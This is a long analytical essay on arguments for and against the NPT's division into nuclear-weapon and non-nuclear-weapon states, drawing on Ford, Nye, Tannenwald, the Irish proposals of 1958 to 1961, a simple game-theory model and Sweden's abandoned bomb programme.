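# Defenses of the NPT's two classes of states against the charge of nuclear apartheid

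## The treaty's two classes of states and the charge against them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970, and nearly every state has since joined. The treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China had nuclear weapons before the treaty existed. They may keep these weapons but must negotiate about disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and admit inspectors who check that they keep the promise.

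Critics call the treaty's division of states nuclear apartheid, after the legal segregation of races in South Africa. Defenders mostly grant that the treaty is unequal but argue that the inequality is justified. The same dispute now extends to proposals to let some states develop the most capable AI systems and keep others from doing so.

### Who counts as a nuclear-weapon state

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Centre for International Law, *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). Five states had done so: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union (since succeeded by Russia) in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

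The drafters gave no reason in the treaty for the cut-off date. No state tested a first device between China in October 1964 and India in 1974, so any date in between would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. The important decision was to include China and exclude any state that tested later. The cut-off was already eighteen months past when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing a test.

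The definition depends on a state's history, not its current arsenal. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since 1967, and most observers believe Israel has a small arsenal, yet none of the four can join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. A nuclear-weapon state that scrapped its last warhead would still meet the definition. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member then on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspection body. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block a change.

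India had particular reason to object to the cut-off date. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. The cut-off made China a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty whether or not it signed (it joined only in 1992, as did France), while India could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

### What each class owes

Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. It does not bar one nuclear-weapon state from helping another build more. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) shows that V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate at the Geneva talks that produced the treaty, noticed this omission in the draft and thought it might be a drafting error. The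 omission remained in the final text.

In Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The ban also covers any other nuclear explosive device, including one meant for digging canals or mines.

The widest practical difference between the classes is in Article III, which requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards (inspections and accounting) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald notes that they accept safeguards voluntarily and that inspectors cover only a tiny fraction of their facilities. She contrasts this with the treaties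 on chemical and biological weapons, which impose the same bans on every member. Inspections also burden the states that must accept them, because they cost money and can expose commercial secrets.

The technical case for part of this difference is that safeguards exist to detect the diversion of material from peaceful use into weapons, and a state that openly makes weapons has no such diversion to hide. Trivedi thought this reasoning was backwards. He told the committee that if anyone deserved suspicion, it was "the powerful, the armed and the possessors of weapons". The inspection article was still blank when he spoke, and he asked that its text omit the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" if the draft singled those states out. The article the negotiators adopted opens with an undertaking by "Each Non-nuclear-weapon State Party".

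The treaty formally treats the two classes equally on peaceful nuclear technology. Article IV recognises the right of all members to develop nuclear energy "without discrimination", provided that they respect Articles I and II, and commits members that can help others develop it to do so. The limits of this right are disputed because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of civil nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s still hoped to use for excavation. The charge to these states would exclude the cost of research.

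Article VI obliges every member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It formally binds both classes, though only one has nuclear arsenals to cut. It sets no deadline, and Tannenwald points out that no body monitors disarmament the way the IAEA monitors the non-nuclear states' pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet draft of August 1967 addressed these matters only in the preamble, and Mexico proposed a separate article on negotiations.

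Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It also provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period. In 1995 the members chose to extend it indefinitely.

### The charge in its own words

IDSA's *NPT@50*, a brief from an Indian defence research institute, traces the phrase "atomic apartheid" to Indian statements in Geneva on 23 May 1967 and 27 February 1968, while the treaty was being negotiated. India was attacking an American proposal to provide civil nuclear explosions to other states as a commercial service while forbidding them devices of their own. The brief credits the phrase to M. A. Husain, although the Geneva committee's surviving lists of delegates from June to October 1967 show Trivedi representing India, and Trivedi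 complained that September of a "super-commercial monopoly" in civil nuclear explosions. His September speech does not use the word apartheid, but it makes the broader complaint that the word later came to stand for, that the draft reserved "exclusive rights, privileges and options" for certain armed and powerful countries and placed its prohibitions on "the threatened and the unarmed".

Thirty years later, Jaswant Singh (1998) popularized the phrase in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, was defending the nuclear tests India had carried out that May. He condemned "differentiated standards of national security" and asked why weapons that made five states safer should be dangerous in Indian hands. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the treaty's 1995 conference, also used the phrase. In a memoir that Tannenwald quotes, he warned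 that there was little hope for non-proliferation in "a world structured by the rules of nuclear apartheid".

The complaint about civil explosions now looks weak. Canada's delegate reported to the Geneva committee that experts drafting a United Nations study had found no difference between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a military one, and Husain admitted in a private note of April 1968 that the distinction was scientifically untenable. A right to civil explosives would therefore have been a right to the bomb. Iranian officials have since revived the technological version of the charge and applied it to nuclear fuel. Foreign Policy In Focus, a commentary site, quotes President Ahmadinejad in 2005 objecting to a world in which some states may produce nuclear fuel and sell it to the rest at ten times its value. The argument against the older complaint does not apply to this one, because reactor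 fuel, unlike a nuclear explosive, has a clearly peaceful use.

India's motives were also mixed. In the April 1968 notes that the IDSA brief describes, Husain advised his government to keep arguing about the five powers' growing arsenals to justify a refusal it had already decided on, though he privately doubted that disarmament measures belonged in such a treaty at all. The charge was therefore useful to a state that wanted to keep its own nuclear option open, but it could still be true. Tannenwald observes that states that have no weapons programme and want the treaty to survive regularly voice the same grievances.

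### Three claims and the defenses that meet them

The NPT can be defended without showing that it treats states equally. Tannenwald argues that rules can differ between states if the difference has a principled basis, but that they lose legitimacy when the self-interest of a powerful few replaces that basis. "Apartheid" is a stronger charge than "unequal" because it implies that no such basis could exist. South Africa's rulers forced segregation on the majority, for their own benefit and with no plan to end it. Applied to the NPT, the comparison amounts to three claims: that the hierarchy is imposed, that it serves only the states on top, and that it is permanent. These claims need separate answers because a defense that refutes one may not refute the others.

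Critics who say the treaty was imposed point first to its drafting. Trivedi complained that the two superpowers and their allies had bargained among themselves for about a year before the non-aligned members of the committee saw a full text. Romania's delegate, whose country belonged to the Soviet alliance, said he trusted that the sponsors did not mean "Take it or leave it". The Lok Sabha's *Oral Answers* (1967), the question record of the lower house of India's parliament, records four members asking in July whether the United States and the Soviet Union were pressing India and other countries to sign. A parliamentary question is evidence of suspicion but of little more. Singh's charge of coercion concerned a later event, what he called the "forcing" of an indefinite extension on the world in 1995. Defenders answer that states joined and remain by choice. India's case is hard to use against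 them, because India refused to sign and has never joined.

Two defenses respond to the claim that the treaty serves only the nuclear-weapon states. Either one, if right, would refute it. The first is that states without the bomb gain security themselves, because the treaty also keeps the bomb from their neighbours. The second is extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Singh came close to conceding that other states benefit. He counted most nations as protected by some nuclear power, in a belt from Vancouver to Vladivostok plus Japan, South Korea, Australasia and the Americas, and excluded only Africa and southern Asia. He therefore drew the line of apartheid between protected and unprotected states, rather than between nuclear-weapon states and all others, as Article IX does.

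Showing that unarmed states gain something would not have satisfied Trivedi, however. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he insisted that the non-aligned states wanted every state, armed or unarmed, to stop producing nuclear weapons, and were not asking for compensation of any kind. He thought this was the only way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he did not regard it as disarmament because it would destroy no existing weapons. To answer this demand, a defender of the treaty has to explain why five states may keep building nuclear weapons.

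Canada's delegate, E. L. M. Burns, offered an explanation a week after Trivedi's September speech. He argued in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1967) that earlier United Nations resolutions had used "proliferation" to mean an increase in the number of nuclear powers, not in the size of their arsenals, and that a treaty binding the nuclear powers to disarm was out of reach for the time being. When five people have smallpox, he said, nobody puts off quarantine and vaccination for the rest of the population until the five are cured. This is a fair argument for acting first where action is possible, but the analogy fits the nuclear powers less well, because they chose to acquire their weapons, gained influence from them and remained free under the treaty to build more. Burns himself warned that some states able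 to build the bomb would use the withdrawal clause unless the nuclear powers stopped adding to their stocks within a few years and began to reduce them.

His warning bears on the claim that the inequality is permanent, and the treaty's own terms give that claim a good deal of support. They tie the definition of a nuclear-weapon state to a past date, give each of the five a veto over any amendment and, since 1995, set no expiry date. Romania's delegate had already said in 1967 that a treaty without disarmament measures would "legalize the division of the world". Singh wrote that the extension had legitimised the existing arsenals in perpetuity. Tannenwald finds the same fear among the treaty's supporters, who thought they had joined a treaty that would change the nuclear order and now suspect that it manages the existing one. Defenders reply that the inequality is meant to end, and that Article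 VI commits the members to negotiate its end. This defense depends more than any of the others on what the nuclear-weapon states have done since they signed.

Another defense rejects equality as the right test and leaves the three claims uncontested. Christopher Ford, then a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that nuclear weapons are the first weapons able to destroy humanity, and that complaints about haves and have-nots therefore lose their moral force when applied to them. "Questions of stability are far more important than issues of asymmetric distribution," he wrote, in a passage that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes. He added that stopping the spread of the weapons would remain legitimate even if complete disarmament never came. On this view, the hierarchy would be justified even if it were imposed, lopsided and permanent, as long as it prevented nuclear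 war.

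## The argument that preventing nuclear war matters more than equality

In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Ford (2011) disputed the complaint that the NPT's two classes of states are unfair, which almost every nuclear-armed government seemed to concede. The United States and Britain were promising to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. India and China professed the same aim while adding to their arsenals, and even France and Russia, which Ford thought had little enthusiasm for abolition, seemed a bit embarrassed by their own weapons. Ford thought that perhaps someone should argue publicly that the complaint was mistaken, since none of these governments did.

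Ford began with earlier military monopolies. The Byzantine emperors guarded the recipe for Greek fire, a burning liquid that their forces sprayed at enemies. Norse settlers in North America refused to let the local people have iron swords, and Chinese rulers treated their books on strategy as state secrets. Outsiders wanted these advantages too, and attempts to stop them spreading have mostly failed in the long run. But Ford knew of no case in which the outsiders had called the monopoly unfair and expected the holders to change their behaviour as a result. He concluded that moral criticism of this kind is a modern oddity.

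The history is a poor guide to whether the criticism is right. The emperors relied on secrecy and asked nothing of the Franks or the Persians, whereas the NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to make a legal promise not to acquire them and to allow access to their nuclear plants. Ford himself remarks that the treaty may be unique in generally prohibiting a weapon's spread while accepting that some states have it. A government that has to sign a rule has an obvious reason to ask why the rule treats it differently.

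Ford then put a dilemma to the critics, many of whom say both that the monopoly is unfair because nuclear weapons confer such an advantage and that the holders could safely give them up because they have no real use. If the weapons are useless, going without them is no great injustice, and if they are useful, abolition will be hard. This is a problem for anyone who holds both views, but a critic can hold just one. Singh's complaint in 1998 assumed that the weapons made their owners safer. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA until 2009, thought the treaty unfair for much the same reason, and Tannenwald quotes him as saying that a state with nuclear weapons is "buying insurance against attack". A critic can also consistently think that the weapons help each state that has them but endanger everyone, much as a bigger catch helps each fishing boat but ruins the fishery.

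Ford mainly argues that nuclear weapons are so dangerous that their distribution is a minor matter. He thinks only some biological weapons might be as dangerous. Giving the bomb to more states would make ownership more equal without removing the danger. Disarmament would also make ownership equal, but Ford points out that its campaigners mostly argue from the danger and treat fairness as "just icing". He therefore calls an unequal arrangement that prevents nuclear war "a perfectly good solution".

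All this assumes that more nuclear states would mean more danger, which the political scientist Kenneth Waltz denied. He argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, so their spread could steady regional rivalries as it had steadied the superpowers. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, replies that regions differ in how often they have civil wars and coups, and in how firmly civilians control the armed forces. More nuclear states also mean more chances of an accident and crises with more parties to manage. A state close to getting the bomb passes through what he calls a "valley of vulnerability", which may leave it less secure than before. Nye's argument is stronger, because Waltz's depends on nearly every future nuclear state being careful, and a single careless one could prove it wrong.

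### Nye's conditions

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, defended the inequality on stricter terms a quarter of a century before Ford. He had run nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration and later recalled wondering whether he was morally justified in doing so. He took up the question in an article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985), and a book, *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He argued that unequal possession could be acceptable because, in the world as it stood, either spreading the weapons more evenly or disarming totally would have raised the risk of nuclear war.

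Nye attached four conditions to his defense of the inequality. Nuclear powers had to limit the purpose of their weapons to self-defense and take special care to reduce the risk of their use. The arrangement had to preserve the independence of states and the other values that international order makes possible. The nuclear powers also had to take steps to rely less on their weapons. Ford sets no such conditions in his essay and considers the inequality justified if it prevents catastrophe. Nye makes the nuclear powers' conduct part of the justification, so one that behaves badly weakens its own case.

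Nye changed little when he returned to the book in 2023. He kept its five maxims for nuclear deterrence, which overlap with the four conditions: self-defense is a just but limited cause, nuclear weapons are never normal weapons, harm to innocent people must be minimized, the risk of nuclear war must be reduced in the near term, and reliance on nuclear weapons must be reduced over time. He still considered abolition a worthy long-term goal, but thought the nine states that now have the bomb were unlikely to give it up soon. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet weapons on its soil after 1994, did not persuade him that other states should acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that Ukraine would have needed time and expertise to make those weapons usable, and that the attempt might have brought Russian intervention sooner. The 2023 essay is about when deterrence is just, and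 in it Nye wrote little about why only some states may practise it.

The maxims about reducing risk and reliance matter more than their mild wording suggests. Nye borrows a calculation from the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and governments cut it by a fifth each year, the yearly risks (0.01, 0.008, 0.0064 and so on) add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.8), or about 5 percent for all time. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and Nye stresses that one year's risk depends on earlier events, as when the Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders into caution. Still, a defender who reasons this way cannot be content with a nuclear order that merely holds steady.

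### Whether the same danger counts against the five

Ford concedes that a moral question remains about whether anyone should have nuclear weapons. This is a large concession, because his argument ranks a world with a few nuclear states above a world with many, but not above a world with none. His central premise, that these weapons could end civilization, counts in favour of a world with none. To defend the present holders, he needs a further argument that getting rid of the weapons would be more dangerous than keeping them.

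Nye argues that deterrence has helped produce the longest period without war between great powers in four centuries, because leaders can foresee what a nuclear war would do to them. A state that disarmed alone might tempt an aggressor. Nine rival states would find it hard to disarm together, since the knowledge of how to build the weapons would remain and a government that hid a few warheads would gain an enormous advantage. These are good reasons not to disarm overnight, but they weaken as inspection or relations between the nuclear-armed states improve. They also apply to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as much as to the five states the treaty recognizes, so they cannot justify the treaty's distinction between states that tested a weapon before 1967 and those that did not.

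Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, accepts Nye's maxims but denies that nuclear deterrence meets any of them. Rohlfing (2023) argues in *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence* that self-defense cannot justify a war that might starve people in countries with no part in it. States that want their threats believed must plan and rehearse nuclear strikes, so in practice they treat the weapons as normal. For the same reason, they reject measures that would lower the risk, such as promising not to strike first or taking missiles off high alert. Even if every nuclear-armed state followed every maxim, she adds, humanity would still risk destruction.

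Some of this is an objection to deterrence no matter who practises it, and Nye's answer is that accepting a small risk may be necessary to avoid a larger one. Her point about Russia is harder for him to answer. Russia used nuclear threats to protect its invasion of a non-nuclear-weapon state, which is not self-defense, and Nye himself describes the threats as an attempt to deter a Western response. Russia has therefore broken his first condition. That does not mean Russia's neighbours should get the bomb, if more nuclear-armed states mean more danger. Other members of the treaty also cannot strip Russia of its status as a nuclear-weapon state. Critics can judge states by Nye's conditions, but there is no penalty for breaking them.

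Ford has since written about possession directly, in a chapter of *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a collection from CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. He built the strongest case he could for immediate abolition and then attacked it. The case has four premises: any use of the weapons would be indiscriminate and therefore a crime, any use against another nuclear power would escalate to a full exchange, even a small exchange would wreck the climate with soot, and deterrence will eventually fail. Against the first premise, Ford argues that a state could use a nuclear weapon on warships far out at sea, or set one off harmlessly as a warning. On the second, he accepts that escalation could happen but denies that it must, and notes that the nuclear powers spend heavily on ways to respond to a limited attack without launching their whole arsenal.

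These answers are in tension with Ford's 2011 essay, whose argument depends on the danger being so great that fairness hardly counts beside it. The argument in the later chapter depends on the danger being small enough for some states to keep nuclear weapons and perhaps, in extreme cases, use them. Ford can hold both positions if he treats catastrophe as a possibility that each new nuclear state makes more likely. That view is reasonable, but the case against a fairer arrangement then depends on how much extra risk it would bring, and fairness might win where that risk is tiny.

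### The grievances of states that seek no bomb

Ford suspected that states sometimes complained about unfairness to hide their desire for the bomb. But Tannenwald points to states that complain without wanting it, such as South Korea, an American ally that resented Washington's refusal to let it enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel when Japan and European allies could do both. The head of a Seoul research institute called this "just unfair".

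Tannenwald quotes only half of Ford's sentence. Ford wrote that such arguments would persist "either as a consequence of genuine resentment or as a cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous capabilities, so he allowed that they might be sincere. Even a sincere complaint can be about something that matters less than nuclear war.

Her other reply is stronger because it accepts Ford's own test, the effect on global security. The treaty needs its members' cooperation, and if unfair treatment makes them withhold it, someone who cares only about preventing nuclear war has a reason to care about fairness. Tannenwald reports that states that support the treaty have been reluctant to accept stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and shared arrangements for nuclear fuel. The nuclear powers have also struggled to make these states care more about violations by Iran and North Korea. Brazil's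 delegate told one preparatory meeting that members should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the two classes. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye similarly said that support for the treaty would be hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons, though he added that many states had joined because they worried about their neighbours.

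It is hard to tell how much of the reluctance comes from a sense of unfairness. A government that dislikes paying for inspections has good reason to call them unfair. Tannenwald grants that security and economic interests may play a part, and that the treaty has lasted for decades despite the complaints. Some recent failures of the treaty's review conferences, which its members normally hold every five years, also do not fit her account. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, as the previous two had over other regional issues. The 2015 dispute, about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, did involve the grievance over Israel's arsenal that Tannenwald describes. But in 2022 Russia blocked agreement because of references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied, which had little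 to do with the treaty's two classes.

### Whether the danger serves as a pretext

More suspicious critics accept that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone but ask who gains from the way governments invoke it. The historian E. H. Carr argued in the 1930s that dominant states tend to present their own interest in preserving peace as the interest of the whole world, and these critics see nonproliferation the same way. Because hardly anyone can object to preventing nuclear war, the policy attracts money and support from powerful governments, and people focus on states that might get the bomb instead of those that have it. The policy also keeps weaker states open to pressure that a nuclear arsenal would let them resist.

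Nye (1981), who had recently left government, came close to agreeing. In *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, he argued for preserving the existing rules because international institutions are hard to build and their collapse is risky. He also observed that a national policy ultimately succeeds when the country can turn its own interest into a general principle, and he thought American nonproliferation policy had done this surprisingly well.

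A rule can suit powerful states and still be good for everyone else, so how they act when it gets in their way is more revealing than the fact that it suits them. In 2005 the United States agreed to trade in civil nuclear technology with India, which remained outside the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states founded in response to India's first test, granted India an exception in 2008. India put its civil plants under inspection but could keep its weapons and build more. Tannenwald writes that the deal strengthened a belief among non-nuclear states that the West objects to certain owners of the bomb and not to the bomb itself. Pakistan asked for the same exception, did not get it, and cited India's exception when it blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of material for weapons.

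The 2003 invasion of Iraq exposes a gap in Ford's principle. The American and British governments justified the war largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or was seeking them. If preventing catastrophe easily outweighs fairness, it might also outweigh the prohibition on attacking other states, and a government can invoke the principle on mere suspicion. Defenders of the treaty can point out that IAEA inspectors had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq before the invasion, so the war went against the treaty regime's own evidence. Nye's condition about the independence of states sets a limit that Ford's essay lacks.

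None of these objections gives a state without nuclear weapons a right to acquire them. Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, allows that someone who judges by consequences might keep the treaty's double standard if the gains in security were large, and that states without the bomb might tolerate it for a time, though not permanently, to prevent disaster. The argument from catastrophe supports Article II's ban on new nuclear states if the ban keeps their number down, but it supports little else in the treaty's unequal terms. It gives no reason to exempt the five recognized nuclear states from compulsory inspection of their civil plants or to leave disarmament unmonitored, and members could change both without adding a nuclear state.

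## Why states without the bomb may gain most from stopping its spread

Ford and Nye ask states without nuclear weapons to accept an unequal treaty for the sake of the whole world. Another defense is that these states need the treaty for their own security, more than the nuclear powers do. This argument is older than the treaty and came from Ireland, a small neutral state that neither had nor wanted nuclear weapons.

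### The Irish proposals of 1958 to 1961

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, made this case to a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 1958 (*Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, 1958). He said the states that then had the bomb had great cities to lose and enemies able to hit back, but the weapons would become simpler and cheaper and would reach states with less to lose. A state that got them before its local enemy would have a huge but temporary advantage and a strong temptation to use it. Because great powers usually took sides in local wars, he thought a single "obsolete, Hiroshima-type bomb" could set off a world war, a scenario strategists call catalytic war.

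Aiken's later speeches, which the former Pentagon official Henry Sokolski quotes in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, dealt more with neighbours. In 1959 Aiken predicted "a sort of atomic sauve-qui-peut", a scramble in which states that had lost faith in collective action would each get a bomb to save themselves. In 1962 he compared the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons in a nearby state to a neighbour pushing a gun through the window. A great power could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it might respond to the new nuclear state with limited measures. Neighbours without that ability might see the new bomb as an act of war. This contrast is the main reason to think that states without the bomb gain most from stopping its spread.

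Aiken said the danger would grow "in geometric progression" with the number of nuclear states. The number of pairs that could fight each other grows somewhat more slowly than that. Four nuclear states form 6 pairs, nine form 36, and twenty-five, the number President Kennedy warned of in 1963, form 300, though most of those pairs would have no quarrel. The risk of accidents grows still more slowly. If each nuclear state had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental launch every year, the chance of at least one launch in a given year would be about 0.5 percent with five states and 2.5 percent with twenty-five.

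Seán MacEntee, the health minister and one of Aiken's cabinet colleagues, thought the argument insulted small countries. In *Nuclear Weapons*, MacEntee (1961) called it absurd to suppose that Ireland, Denmark or Sweden would be less responsible with the bomb than Russia or the United States. He may well have been right about Denmark, but the accident calculation assumes that new nuclear powers are exactly as careful as the old ones, and the risk still rises. MacEntee also thought that only highly developed states were likely to have such weapons, but Pakistan and North Korea have since built them.

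Aiken needed four years to get the resolution he wanted. In 1958 he withdrew his draft after a vote on one paragraph, which recognised that more nuclear states would make peace and disarmament harder. Thirty-seven states voted for the paragraph and none against, but 44 abstained, including the United States and other NATO members. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, explains that the United States was arranging to station nuclear weapons with its European allies. The Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, and in December 1961 it unanimously called for a treaty under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons. Articles I and II of the NPT contain much the same bargain.

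### Whether anyone needed paying

Sokolski argues that under the Irish bargain, states without the bomb need nothing in return for joining, whether reactors or promises of disarmament. If every new nuclear state makes accidental and catalytic war more likely, these states benefit from the ban itself, and they also save the cost of an arsenal. Aiken even told them to welcome inspections that the nuclear powers would escape, because the inspections would test methods that disarmament would need later.

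Sokolski thinks this reasoning began to lose ground in 1961, when Sweden proposed that the UN ask states on what conditions they would renounce the bomb. The question implied that a state would normally want one and deserved something in return for going without. Around the same time, theorists of finite deterrence were arguing that a few weapons aimed at a great power's cities would be enough to stop it attacking, which made a small arsenal look worthwhile. By 1965, in Sokolski's account, negotiators took a right to the bomb for granted and were discussing what states should get for giving it up. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the treaty's articles on civil technology, disarmament and withdrawal to this later way of thinking.

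Sokolski finds the two positions hard to reconcile, since a state that believes more nuclear powers mean more danger should not threaten to become one. But a state can bargain over a treaty that benefits it, just as a company haggles over a profitable contract. The answers to Sweden's question also fit Aiken's view fairly well. Of the sixty-two governments that replied, most asked that particular neighbours, or all the states in their region, renounce the bomb too. A successful treaty would meet that condition anyway, so they were hardly asking for anything extra in return. Italy and several others went further, asking for a halt to the superpowers' build-up.

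### A game between two rivals

Aiken wrote in an article that keeping an agreement might be so clearly in every nation's interest that the agreement would not need fully effective physical controls. In October 1961, soon after the article appeared, a diplomat at the U.S. Embassy in Dublin objected in *Article by Mr. Aiken on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1961) that if this were so, nobody would need an agreement, and if it were not, the need for inspection would be very great.

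A simple game shows how restraint can be in both states' interest and still require an agreement and inspectors. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, imagines two rivals that are each deciding whether to build a bomb. Let z be the influence a state gains over an unarmed rival and c the cost of the bomb. With z = 5 and c = 2, a state's payoffs are:

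| | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 0 | −z = −5 |
| **State arms** | z − c = 3 | −c = −2 |

Arming brings a state 3 instead of 0 if its rival abstains, and −2 instead of −5 if its rival arms. Arming is better by z − c = 3 either way, so both states arm and each ends up with −2, when each could have had 0 if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only if z is greater than c. When the bomb costs more than the influence is worth, neither state wants one and a treaty between them changes nothing.

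A state that secretly breaks a mutual promise still gets 3, but inspections can remove the temptation to cheat. Verdier writes q for the chance that a cheater escapes detection. His model also includes rewards and penalties from the nuclear powers, but inspection can work without them if an exposed cheater's rival arms in reply, soon enough to catch up. The cheater then gets −2 instead of 3. On average, cheating brings q(z − c) − (1 − q)c, or qz − c. Keeping the promise brings 0, so it is better whenever q is less than c/z. With these numbers, inspectors must catch more than 60 percent of cheaters. If z doubles to 10, they must catch more than 80 percent, so inspection has to be most reliable where the rivalry is worst. They must also catch cheaters early, because a state that learns of its rival's bomb from a test has already lost the race.

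Verdier's payoffs leave out the danger that worried Aiken, that of accidents and nuclear war. In the table, two rivals that both abstain save only the cost of their weapons, c. If each can also expect harm h from that danger when both are armed, both arming gives each −c − h, and joint restraint is worth c + h to each. With h = 2, each gains 4 from the treaty instead of 2.

### Sweden and the German bomb

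Sweden is Verdier's example of a state for which the treaty itself was enough. Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* describes a programme that lasted more than twenty years and could have produced a nuclear arsenal. In 1963 the prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said Sweden did not want to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that a great-power agreement to end nuclear tests and stop more states from getting the bomb would spare his government the choice.

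Erlander's position does not quite fit the game, because he described a country that wanted the bomb only if West Germany got it. With Verdier's payoffs, a state that would arm in reply to its rival would also arm if the rival abstained, since the advantage is z − c in both cases. The payoffs can represent Erlander's position if a state gains less from being the only one armed than it loses from being the only one unarmed. Suppose Sweden would gain 1 in influence from having the bomb alone but lose 5 if only its rival had it. With c at 2, arming alone would bring 1 − 2 = −1, so Sweden would do best to abstain as long as West Germany did. Inspectors would only have to reassure each side about the other, since neither would be tempted to cheat while the other abstained. Sokolski's claim that nobody needed paying is strongest in this version of the game, and the replies to the UN's question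 suggest that many governments saw their position this way.

Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb. The National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* (2016) reports that by the mid-1960s Erlander had privately decided against it and was putting off requests for research money from the head of the armed forces. An American intelligence memorandum, Denney's *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (1967), judged that defense cuts had made a Swedish bomb even less likely. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, fifteen months before West Germany, although West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its own territory. The fear of a German bomb was probably real, but it was not the only thing keeping the Swedish programme alive, and Sweden did not make a binding German signature a condition for ending it.

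### Which states gain, and against whom

The U.S. Delegation to the 2010 NPT Review Conference wrote in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010) that the barrier to proliferation "enhances the individual security of every state". On Aiken's reasoning this is true in one respect, because every state is safer if a catalytic war is less likely. Countries such as Mexico and Senegal, which had peaceful neighbours and no plans for a bomb, got that benefit and gave up nothing they wanted.

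A state gains more from stopping the bomb's spread when its main rival has no bomb but could build one. Argentina and Brazil were such a pair, and each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. They solved the problem largely by themselves, setting up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and joining the NPT only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Their case supports the argument that both rivals are better off if neither builds a bomb, but it also shows that two rivals can sometimes get this benefit without a worldwide treaty that divides states into classes.

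The argument is much weaker when the rival already has nuclear weapons and may keep them. The treaty does not let Ukraine trade its restraint for Russia's. In the game, Russia has already armed, so Ukraine's choice is between −5 without a bomb and −2 with one, and treaty membership holds it to −5. Ukraine would still be right to abstain if trying to get a bomb led to an outcome worse than −5, for instance by bringing an earlier invasion, as Nye fears. That would be a reason not to build a bomb, but the treaty would still not protect Ukraine from Russia. Ukraine does gain some security from its other neighbours having no nuclear weapons.

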